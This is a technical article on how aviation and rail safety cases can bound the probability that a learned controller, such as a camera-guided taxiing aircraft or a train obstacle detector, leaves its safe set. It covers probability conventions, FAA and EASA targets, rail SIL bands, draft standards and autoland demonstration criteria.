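# Bounding the probability that a learned controller leaves its safe set: evidence for aviation and rail safety cases

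## What it means to bound the probability of leaving a safe set

A learned controller is a control function, or the perception that drives one, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or simulated experience instead of writing it as rules. Examples include a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images and an obstacle detector that decides when a driverless train brakes. Before such a system carries passengers, its builders have to argue that it is safe enough. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. European rail practice explicitly requires a safety case. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aviation, rail and car engineers in a Toulouse working group, an independent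 assessor must examine the system and its safety case before an application for safety approval can go forward.

A safety case may include a numerical claim, such as "the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway during this taxi is at most ε". That claim has a definite meaning only once its author has specified what counts as leaving, how long the exposure lasts and where the randomness comes from.

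### The closed loop and its safe set

The controller, the vehicle, the sensors and the environment act on one another over time. Engineers call the whole arrangement the closed loop and write it, in discrete time, as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at control step k (position, heading, speed and whatever else the next step depends on), π is the controller, which turns the state into a command, and f describes the physics of the vehicle. The disturbance w(k) collects the random influences on the vehicle or its sensors, such as wind, noise or changing rail adhesion. A camera-based controller receives an image, which depends on the state, light and weather, instead of the state itself. Its command therefore also depends on w(k), although the short notation doesn't show this.

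The safe set is the set of states in which the hazard has not occurred. A convenient way to describe it is with a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this for a four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide. For an aircraft on a taxiway, let y be the sideways distance from the centreline and b the largest distance at which every wheel is still on the pavement. Then h(x) = b² − y², and the aircraft leaves the safe set as soon as y exceeds b on either side.

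The violation probability is the probability that the closed loop leaves the safe set at least once within a stated horizon of H steps. The claim in the safety case puts a ceiling on it:

P(x(k) is outside the safe set for at least one k from 0 to H) ≤ ε.

"At least once" is deliberately strict. An aircraft that puts a wheel on the grass has left the safe set, even if it steers back and finishes its taxi on the pavement. The probability must also be stated over a time horizon. Mestres and colleagues point out that if the disturbance has no upper limit on its size, as in the usual bell-curve model of a gust, the state leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1. In that case, no controller can keep the aircraft on the taxiway indefinitely.

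The train example shows why the claim must also include the starting state. Let the safe set be d > 0, where d is the distance to an obstacle on the track. Suppose the train is running at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, when it detects an obstacle 700 metres ahead and brakes at once. If the rails allow a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², it stops after 643 metres. If wet leaves cut that to 0.5 m/s², it needs 900 metres and hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. For this starting state, the violation probability is the probability that the achievable deceleration falls below 0.64 m/s². From 300 metres the train would need 1.5 m/s², and if its brakes cannot deliver that, the violation probability is 1, even though the train is still inside the safe set. Mestres and colleagues define safety over a horizon for every starting state in the safe set. A train cannot meet that definition when the safe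 set is d > 0, so its safety case has to specify a smaller set of starting states or shrink the safe set to the states from which the train can still stop.

The probability also depends on how often each kind of weather, surface and lighting occurs. The operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system may operate and for which its evidence is meant to hold, should specify these frequencies. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a paper led by engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, ask the applicant for an exhaustive list of those conditions and their expected proportions. Changing the proportions can change the probability even when the controller and the list of permitted conditions stay the same. Suppose a controller leaves the taxiway with probability 10⁻⁸ per taxi in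 clear air and 10⁻⁵ in fog. The overall probability is about 1.1×10⁻⁷ if one taxi in a hundred is in fog, and about 5.1×10⁻⁷ if one in twenty is.

### A bound, a confidence and an accuracy

People use "reliability" for at least three largely unrelated numbers: a bound ε on the violation probability, the confidence 1−δ in a bound obtained from data, and a network's accuracy on a test set.

The bound ε applies to future runs of the closed loop, in which the gusts, sensor noise and starting states are random. If an engineer could compute the violation probability exactly from a known model, the guarantee would include ε but no δ.

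A bound estimated from a sample needs a confidence level because the sample is random. Suppose engineers simulate 3,000 independent taxi runs and see no departure from the pavement. If the true violation probability were 10⁻³ or more, they would get this result at most about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000). They can therefore claim ε = 10⁻³ with confidence 1−δ = 95%. This means that the procedure, repeated many times with fresh data, would produce a true bound at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the aircraft stays on the pavement, and by itself it doesn't limit how far the true probability exceeds the bound in the remaining cases.

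A very small ε with an ordinary δ is therefore a weaker claim than it looks. In the methods that Mestres and colleagues derive from samples, the data affect both the controller's commands and the evidence for them. The probability of leaving the safe set, averaged over both the draw of the data and the run that follows, is then only known to be at most ε + δ. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05, that sum is almost exactly 0.05. The confidence these methods provide also falls as the horizon grows. If the statement for a single step holds with confidence 1−β, the statement for H steps holds with confidence 1−Hβ. An hour at ten control steps a second has 36,000 steps, so 95% confidence over the hour requires a β of about 1.4×10⁻⁶ at each step.

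(The letters are not standard. Mestres and colleagues use δ for a probability per step and 1−β for the confidence, and the Toulouse white paper uses δ for the confidence level in one passage and for an error margin in another.)

Test-set accuracy is the share of labelled examples that a network gets right. Delseny and colleagues distinguish the average error on a dataset, which anyone can measure, from the expected error over the distribution that generates the inputs, which nobody can compute without knowing that distribution. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, that a network whose weights no longer change gives the same answer to the same input every time, right or wrong. Because only the inputs vary by chance, the network's expected error, or "failure probability", is the total probability of all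 the inputs on which it is wrong. A test set estimates this probability only if its images appear as often in the test as they do in service.

Even a perfect estimate of the network's accuracy would not give the violation probability, which also depends on how the errors are spread over time. Suppose a controller processes ten images a second during taxis of ten minutes. Ten taxis produce 60,000 images, and a network that is 99.9% accurate misjudges about 60 of them. If those 60 are scattered, each wrong steering command lasts a tenth of a second before the next image corrects it, and perhaps no aircraft comes near the edge of the taxiway. If all 60 come in a row, because low sun on wet concrete has hidden the centreline, one aircraft steers on a false estimate for six seconds. At 30 knots, the top taxiing speed in Pai's example, it covers 93 metres in that time. The accuracy is 99.9% in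 both cases, but the violation probability per taxi could be close to zero in the first and one in ten in the second.

Dependence between misses can change the probability of missing a sign in every image by many orders of magnitude. Pai gives the example of a warning system that looks for no-entry signs beside the taxiway and judges each sign from 12 successive images. Suppose the network misses a sign in one image out of a thousand. The probability that it misses all 12 is 10⁻³⁶ if the misses are independent, but 10⁻³ if the same glare or dirt spoils every image of a given sign. The real probability is somewhere between these, and we can't determine it from per-image accuracy alone.

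Accuracy on a test set does not account for feedback. When the network controls a vehicle, a wrong output changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which image the network receives next. That image may come from a position and heading absent from the test data. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Delseny and colleagues contrast failing to detect a pedestrian, which can be fatal, with braking for a pedestrian who is not there, which they class as major.

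A safety case must also infer true error from measured error. Delseny and colleagues examine a classical theorem that bounds the gap between error on the training data and error in operation. For a model of a complexity typical of deep learning, keeping that gap to 10⁻⁵ takes around 10¹⁵ training examples, and they call the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice. A test set kept apart from training avoids this difficulty because the network was not fitted to it. The test set supports a statement about single images, at a stated confidence level. Extending that statement to an entire aircraft taxi or train journey requires a further argument about how errors cluster and how the vehicle responds to them.

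### The numerical targets

For large aeroplanes, how small ε must be depends on the severity of the failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on acceptable ways to comply with the agency's system safety rule, grades failure conditions by their effects and gives an upper limit on the average probability per flight hour for each grade. This limit is called a quantitative safety objective. The last column below converts it to an average probability per control step, at ten steps a second.

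| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour | Average per control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 2.8×10⁻⁸ |
| Major | Significant reduction in margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8×10⁻¹² |
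| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ |

The FAA treats these limits as guidelines, so meeting them is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough. It words each limit as "on the order of" and accepts calculated values that exceed the limit by up to a factor of two for major conditions and a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones, sometimes more. It requires no numerical analysis for minor conditions.

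The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing an accident rate among failure conditions. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Regulators attributed roughly a tenth of that rate to aircraft systems and assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. A learned controller is seldom allotted the full limit for a condition, because other faults can lead to the same condition. In Pai's example, the loss of the warning is a minor condition with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and the fault tree allots 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses.

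These limits apply to failure conditions, which traditionally start with something breaking. Pai notes that aviation has so far allocated and verified such numbers only for hardware, and relies on disciplined development for software instead. A learned controller can steer off a taxiway while every part works as built, so to use the table, an applicant has to count a wrong output as a failure, as Pai does explicitly.

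Rail also uses hourly rates. A tolerable hazard rate is the upper limit on how often a hazard may occur per hour, and a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, sets how rigorously a supplier must develop the function that guards against the hazard. In the commonly quoted bands for European signalling, SIL 4 covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour for one function, SIL 3 runs up to 10⁻⁷, SIL 2 up to 10⁻⁶ and SIL 1 up to 10⁻⁵. A safety case should take the bands from the edition of EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, that applies to the project, rather than from a second-hand list like this one. The SIL 4 band starts at the same 10⁻⁹ as aviation's catastrophic limit, but the two figures are not interchangeable, because the rail figure is a failure rate for a single function and the aviation figure is an average probability for a condition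 of the whole aircraft, whatever combination of faults causes it.

### Steps, missions and hours

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is equivalent to an average of 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ per step. This average is exact even when the steps influence one another, because the probability of a violation during the hour is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the loop leaves the safe set for the first time at that step. The risk can still differ between steps. For example, nearly all the risk while an aircraft taxis may come from two tight turns.

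Mestres and colleagues prove that if a loop still inside the safe set leaves it at the next step with probability at most p, whatever its current state, then the probability of a violation over H steps is at most 1 − (1−p)^H. For small p this is close to H times p. In their robot simulation, p was 0.1 and the horizon was 20 steps of a tenth of a second, so the bound after two seconds is 0.88, which is almost no guarantee. A much smaller fraction of the simulated runs left the corridor, so the bound was also loose. They attribute this partly to limited knowledge of the disturbance and partly to the method, which examines one state at a time and ignores the rest of the trajectory. Tighter bounds proved from a model also have to be read against the length of time they cover.

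Missions are harder to convert than steps, because an hour can contain many of them or none. Take a controller with a proven bound of 2×10⁻⁷ per ten-minute taxi, on an aircraft that taxis twice per flight and flies for four hours. The same bound then reads as

- 3.3×10⁻¹¹ per control step, on average,
- 1.2×10⁻⁶ per hour of taxiing,
- 4×10⁻⁷ per flight,
- 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, if one spreads it over the four hours in the air.

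Suppose the safety assessment classes leaving the taxiway as hazardous. The last figure meets the limit of 10⁻⁷, but the FAA does not accept it. When a condition can arise only in certain phases of flight, the circular applies the requirement per flight, so that hours of cruise do not lower the calculated risk. It then divides the per-flight probability by one hour to get a rate. Here the rate is 4×10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit even with the allowed factor of three. A long-haul operator and a commuter airline with the same controller would therefore face the same requirement.

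Published targets follow no single convention. Durand and colleagues state theirs per approach to landing, in a table they label notional. They give 10⁻⁹ for an erroneous pitch angle, which they class as catastrophic, and 10⁻⁴ for a runway that the vision system fails to detect, which they class as major. With one approach per flight, that 10⁻⁴ becomes 10⁻⁴ per flight hour under the circular's rule, ten times the circular's limit for a major condition. The different units make this mismatch easy to miss. Pai halves the 4×10⁻⁴ for missed signs to 2×10⁻⁴, assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average four-hour flight. He still states the result per flight, though the division makes it more like a target per sign.

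Converting an obstacle detector's failure probability per mission into a failure rate per hour requires knowing how often obstacles appear. Delseny and colleagues give an example from road traffic. A recognition system that errs on one obstacle in a thousand, and meets one obstacle a minute in a city, fails 6×10⁻² times per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same system fails 10⁻³ times per hour. On a fenced railway obstacles are far rarer. If one appeared every 10,000 operating hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour would let the train fail to stop for one obstacle in 10,000. Most of the safety in that calculation comes from the fence, so the figure does not apply to a line without one.

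The FAA limits how far an applicant may use rarity in this way. If the aeroplane is designed to handle a discrete condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the FAA says the analysis should usually set the probability of encountering that condition to 1. It publishes accepted probabilities for some other operational and environmental conditions, and an applicant who wants to use a different figure has to support it with statistically valid data or service experience. If a camera-guided aircraft is approved to fly in fog, setting the probability of fog to 1 means that the bound has to hold in fog, however rare fog is.

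## What aviation and rail rules ask of a learned controller

Aviation and rail engineers assign a failure probability to hardware but only a level of development rigour to software. A learned controller runs as software, but its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time, so neither treatment fits it well. Regulators are still deciding which to apply, and the most detailed draft standard, which is for aviation, excludes functions whose failure could kill people.

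### Why software has no failure rate

Nobody can predict when a particular camera or brake valve will wear out, overheat or crack, but a large fleet of identical parts fails at a fairly steady rate. Engineers enter that rate in a fault tree, a diagram from which they calculate the probability that a whole system fails. Software does not wear out, but a program with a design error produces the same wrong output every time the same input and internal state recur. Engineers call such an error a systematic fault, and they try to remove it instead of estimating how often it will appear.

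How much developers must do to guard against a software fault depends on what the fault could cause. Under DO-178C, the software standard that American and European aviation authorities accept, a developer assigns each piece of software a level from A to E. Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, requires the developer to meet 71 objectives. Level D, for minor conditions, has 26. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in each decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. DO-178C warns that a level is not a failure rate and that safety assessors cannot use it as one.

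EN 50129 makes the same split for rail. A signalling supplier calculates a rate for random hardware failures and treats systematic failures as unquantifiable. To claim SIL 4, the supplier needs both a calculated rate in the SIL 4 band and software developed with the techniques that EN 50716, the railway software standard, prescribes for that level.

The convention rests on a judgement about evidence. A design error shows up as often as the inputs that trigger it, but developers seldom know how often that is, and testing cannot establish a frequency as low as aviation needs. To claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone takes about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years on a single aircraft, and any change to the code casts doubt on the hours already flown. People wrote the code from stated requirements, so developers can offer better evidence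 by having others trace each line back to its requirement, review it and test it.

### The case for giving a network one

Neural networks largely lack that better evidence. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, point out that nobody can read a requirement from a network's weights. They add that the usual measure of test coverage is meaningless for a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. Networks are also harder to repair than conventional code, in which a programmer can correct the line that causes a bug. If a network misses three signs in a test of 10,000, its developer can only retrain it, which may fix those three but make it miss others.

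The argument for a probability is the one Pai makes: a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, is deterministic, but its inputs arrive at random. Write E for the set of inputs on which the network gives a wrong output, and D for the distribution of inputs in the operational design domain. The network's error frequency is

p = P(X is in E), with X drawn from D.

This definition would also apply to ordinary code, but in practice the size of E differs. Developers of well-made avionics code hope that E is empty, or at least so small that no feasible test will hit it. A network with p = 10⁻³ will make about ten errors in a test of 10,000 images, so its developer can estimate the error frequency and can't claim that it is zero.

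Published descriptions of whether AI systems are deterministic seem to conflict. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of a working group at the European aviation-electronics standards body, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. That is wrong for a frozen network, unless its hardware introduces small variations in the arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs probabilistic but neither random nor unpredictable. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the standard they are drafting together, treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only the surrounding hardware, such as sensors, graphics processors and memory, as random. Yet the same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

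The two halves of that slide are consistent if the requirement itself contains a rate. Suppose the requirement is that the network shall miss at most one sign in a thousand within its operational design domain. A network that meets this requirement is "correct" even though it misses some signs, and it still either passes or fails. The safety assessor then has a number to put in the fault tree, as Pai does.

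An assessor can't treat a network's error rate like a hardware failure rate. If two independent cameras each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if two copies of a network that misses one sign in a thousand receive the same images, they miss the same signs, so the probability that both miss a sign is still 10⁻³. Two different networks trained on similar images would do better, but how much better has to be measured.

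Hardware failure rates also vary little between airports, whereas p varies with local conditions. If low sun along an east–west taxiway makes the network miss signs, it will miss them repeatedly at airports with that layout. The fleet average can be 10⁻³ while an operator based at one of those airports sees a rate many times higher. Anyone who departs from the software convention therefore has to state the distribution D along with p and account for errors that occur in clusters. A bound on the closed loop's violation probability accounts for the clustering because it counts whole runs rather than single images, but it depends on D just as much.

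### Aviation: proposals and a draft standard

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and amends the basic aviation regulation, is one source of pressure for new rules in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The notice covers systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and Ryan still described it as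 a future step.

NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal, so it is not yet binding. In its summary, EASA expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety but gives no permitted error rate for a learned function. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 2) comes closer to giving one. It defines "learning assurance" as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used.

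LM-04 calls for a bound on the network's error, not on the vehicle's resulting behaviour. It is hard to meet by theory alone because the classical theorem Delseny and colleagues examined needs an impractical amount of training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on varied data, and EASA has funded the MLEAP research project to look for practical ways of doing this.

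The severity of a failure limits where such a bound could be used. EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at level A or B, the levels normally assigned to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. It also accepts only supervised learning done before deployment, in which developers fit the network to examples with known right answers. If a safety assessment classes leaving the taxiway as hazardous, a network that alone keeps the aircraft on the taxiway is not eligible, however small its ε. For now, the relevant limits are 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major conditions and 10⁻³ for minor ones.

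System design may offer a way round this. Aircraft development practice allows one of two independent items a lower level if the other carries the higher level and can prevent the failure condition. This is one attraction of a fallback controller, which is simpler, conventionally assured, and takes over when a monitor finds the learned controller outside its limits. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA grants no reduction merely because the network is one part of a larger system. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the uses EASA has in view. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual landing among them, and Durand and colleagues classed an erroneous pitch angle on approach as catastrophic.

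On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes two additions relevant to learned controllers: reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, usually in simulation, and "advanced automation", EASA's Level 3, in which the human end user may be remote or absent. According to EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), a Level 1 system supports a person's decisions and a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight. The levels describe the human role, so they cannot replace a severity class. A Level 1 landing aid can mislead a pilot into a fatal accident, while a Level 3 system might only sort maintenance reports.

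In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, an engineer often cannot count a network's wrong outputs. An image of a no-entry sign has a correct label, but a steering command on a gusty taxiway often has no single correct value, which leaves the set E of wrong outputs undefined. The engineer can still count the runs that end off the pavement, so the violation probability may be the only error rate available for this kind of controller.

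Applicants are waiting for a joint standard, published as ED-324 by EUROCAE and as ARP6983 by SAE International, the US-based engineering standards body. The joint committee began work in 2019. In August 2025 it was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records the standard as still unpublished on 2 October 2026, and in late October EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

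The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C or its equivalent for ground systems. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee plans a second issue that covers more techniques and a study, due on 30 June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A controller trained by trial and error in a simulator will therefore have no agreed aviation standard before the second half of 2027, and probably not for some time after that.

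The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is not drafting a general rule and works from individual applications. Collins Aerospace brought it a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function. The company described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded an agreed means of compliance in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses for certification questions that existing guidance does not settle. Being a small part of a larger product did not reduce the assurance the network needed.

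The FAA has also drawn up, from its exchanges with industry, six characteristics on which applicants should base their requirements. Two of them are statistical. "Expected error" measures how far the model's predictions are wrong, and "level of confidence" quantifies how good its output is. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who report the list, add that the FAA finds ED-324 too concerned with the development process and not enough with the finished network. Under the software convention, evidence of a sound process replaces a measurement that nobody can make. The FAA's view makes more sense for a network, because developers can measure its errors, at least at the rates that apply to levels C and D. They can't do this for levels A and B, because no realistic test set is large enough to measure a rate of 10⁻⁷.

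*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report from June 2026, covers work done between 2021 and 2024. It evaluates ways to verify learned systems and limit the damage when they err, including run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system during operation. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and better methods for managing uncertainty in models. Its abstract gives no acceptable error rate, and the report is research, so it does not bind applicants.

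### Rail: general rules that never mention training

The broadest rail rule is the EU's common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, Regulation 402/2013. A company that makes a significant change to the railway has to identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in acceptable use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body checks the result.

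A 2015 amendment added numerical design targets for technical systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

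A proven bound on a learned function's errors seems to be the right kind of evidence for such a target, but the amendment requires more for systematic failures. It defines these as failures that occur repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs or environmental conditions. A network that misses obstacles whenever the sun is low fits this definition closely. For such failures, the company must meet the target and also apply safety and quality processes that match it and come from recognised standards. Those standards come from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, which wrote them for programmed functions.

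EN 50126 sets out the life cycle of a railway system, from defining the system and its operating context through risk analysis to monitoring in service. For signalling, EN 50129 sets the content of the safety case and the SIL bands. A detector that takes over the driver's task of watching the track is not a signalling system in the usual sense, so a project may have to justify applying EN 50129 to it. EN 50716, which replaced two older software standards in 2023, grades development techniques by integrity level but attaches no failure rate to the software they produce. One of the standards it replaced, EN 50128, listed artificial intelligence as a technique for software to correct its own faults, and did not recommend it for any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

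None of the three prescribes a way to judge whether training data are adequate, or how often a trained function may be wrong. A rail company therefore can't show that the risk is acceptable just by following a code of practice. It can compare a learned obstacle detector with the driver it replaces, if drivers' reliability at spotting obstacles is known, or it can estimate the risk explicitly, using a bound on the violation probability. The German research project safe.trAIn has built a safety case for a driverless train's obstacle detector under these rules. The AI Act amends the EU's rail interoperability directive, so future rail rules will have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

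### The five claims behind a bound

In both aviation and rail, a safety case that relies on a bound has to establish five things. For the taxiing aircraft, they are as follows.

1. **The safe set captures the hazard.** Keeping the sideways distance y within b has to rule out every way of putting a wheel on the grass. It does not rule out hitting another aircraft on the centreline, which needs a safe set of its own.
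2. **The model covers the real system in the operational design domain.** The tyres, gusts, surfaces and camera images in the equations or the simulator have to match the real ones, or err on the cautious side.
3. **The bound holds on that model for the network as deployed.** The calculation has to use the weights and the number format that run on the aircraft, not an earlier version on a developer's workstation.
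4. **Exposure converts the bound to the sector's target.** A bound per taxi has to become a probability per flight hour by the FAA's rules.
5. **The operator detects departures from the assumptions in service.** If the aircraft meets a surface or a kind of light that the model left out, something has to notice in time.

Current rules have an established place for the claims about the hazard and the exposure. Aviation applicants carry out a functional hazard assessment, which the ED-324 committee keeps as the starting point for learned systems, and rail companies keep a hazard record. The conversion to hours follows published conventions in both sectors, but the result is meaningful only if the authority agrees to count a network's wrong output as a failure with a frequency. EASA has not settled whether to do this for learned functions, and the EU's rail definitions weigh against doing so.

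Detection in service has a place too, but without a number. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and EN 50126 makes performance monitoring a phase of the life cycle. The arithmetic calls for more than that. Let q be the probability that a taxi breaks one of the assumptions, and c the share of those cases that a monitor catches in time for a safe stop. In the worst case every break that the monitor misses ends on the grass, so

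violation probability ≤ ε + q(1−c).

If ε is 10⁻⁷, one taxi in 10,000 falls outside the assumptions, and the monitor catches 99% of those, the total is 1.1×10⁻⁶, eleven times the bound the engineers proved. The monitor would have to catch 99.9% for the added term to equal ε. The safety case therefore also needs evidence for q and c, which a general promise to monitor doesn't provide.

The rules only partly cover the claim about the model. EASA asks for a stated operational domain, representative data and validation evidence covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system's operation into a design domain for the learned component. A bound also needs more than representative images, because a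 network can pass every test on its data while the simulator behind the bound overestimates tyre grip.

The rules for the deployed network come close to requiring what a bound needs, but they don't cover anything beyond the network's output. EASA's objective LM-06 requires developers to document every change between the trained model and the one on board, and to show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour. ED-324 is to include a similar check after integration, because engineers can't do it on separate pieces of software or hardware. Proofs about networks are welcome in principle. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. It showed that such proofs can support several of EASA's objectives, but concluded that the tools do not yet scale to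 large models.

All of this concerns how a network responds to given inputs. Even LM-04, the objective on bounds, does not cover the feedback from each output to the next input. An applicant with a bound on the closed loop would have to negotiate its acceptance case by case, through an FAA issue paper or the special conditions that EASA uses for early applications.

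## Probability limits that certification already accepts

Aviation and rail authorities already accept probability bounds for conventional control functions, though they have no settled way to accept one for the closed loop of a learned controller. An automatic landing system must land the aircraft inside a set area of the runway, and a train's emergency brake must slow it at least as hard as the onboard computer assumes, each with a stated probability. Engineers judge a collision avoidance system by how often it lets two aircraft come dangerously close. They compute these probabilities by simulation, and use test landings, brake tests or radar tracks to show that the simulation is realistic. Most of that argument would still apply to a learned controller that reads a few physical measurements, but much less of it to one that reads camera images.

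### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows a radio guidance signal down to the runway, often in fog. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists five ways a touchdown can go wrong and gives an acceptable probability for each. In the average case, every variable follows its expected distribution. In the limit case, one variable, such as the centre of gravity, stays at its worst value while the others vary as usual.

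| Touchdown outside the limits | Average case | Limit case |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| More than 823 m past the threshold (914 m in the limit case) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

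These are violation probabilities with a horizon of one landing. The safe set is a box on the runway plus limits on load and bank angle. Summing the average-case figures shows that the probability of leaving the set in any of the five ways is at most 4.1×10⁻⁶ per landing. The set has some margin, because outer gear 21 m from the centreline is still 1.5 m inside the runway edge.

EASA's two columns also address a problem that affects learned controllers, where a good fleet average hides poor performance at one airport. The average-case figures cover all the runways on which the aircraft may operate. For a particular runway with known features, EASA lets the applicant use the limit-case figures as the pass criterion, so the risk at that runway may be up to ten times the average.

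The FAA published its equivalent, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, on 20 May 2026 as AC 20-191. Its limits for normal operation match EASA's average case. If the system also steers the aircraft after touchdown, the probability that the outer tyres go more than 21 m from the centreline before the aircraft reaches a safe taxi speed must also be at most 10⁻⁶. The FAA uses the 10⁻⁵ figure for a different purpose from EASA, applying it to satellite-guided landings during an undetected fault in the guidance signal. The applicant must assume that the fault has occurred, however rare it is.

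The FAA is much stricter about malfunctions of the landing system itself. Any malfunction that prevents a safe landing or a go-around must have a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less, unless the system warns the pilot in time to intervene. The FAA defines a safe landing by almost the same box on the runway, so the limit for undetected malfunctions is about a thousandth of the limit for a working system, which may miss the box about once in a million landings.

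The probability an applicant must demonstrate depends on which of these limits would apply to a network's mistakes. The FAA's limits for normal operation cover fault-free equipment, including in "rare normal" conditions such as unusually strong winds. A frozen network that misjudges the runway in low sun has not broken, and low sun is a normal condition, so an applicant could argue for the 10⁻⁶ limit. An assessor could reply that this limit was meant for systems that gusts push slightly off target, and that a network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway has malfunctioned. The circular covers landings guided by radio and satellite signals and does not settle which reading is right.

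#### How 100 landings support one in a million

Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10⁻⁶ would take about three million landings without a miss. EASA says that applicants typically fly 100. If all 100 stay inside the box, they alone show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The rest of the evidence has to come from the simulation, which the flights are meant to validate.

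The simulation varies flap settings, weight, centre of gravity, wind, turbulence, equipment tolerances and errors in the guidance signal. EASA and the FAA publish acceptable models of wind and guidance errors, so applicants don't have to invent those distributions. Applicants also have to test approaches over uneven ground in front of the runway, such as a sea wall with a 6 m step, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below the aircraft.

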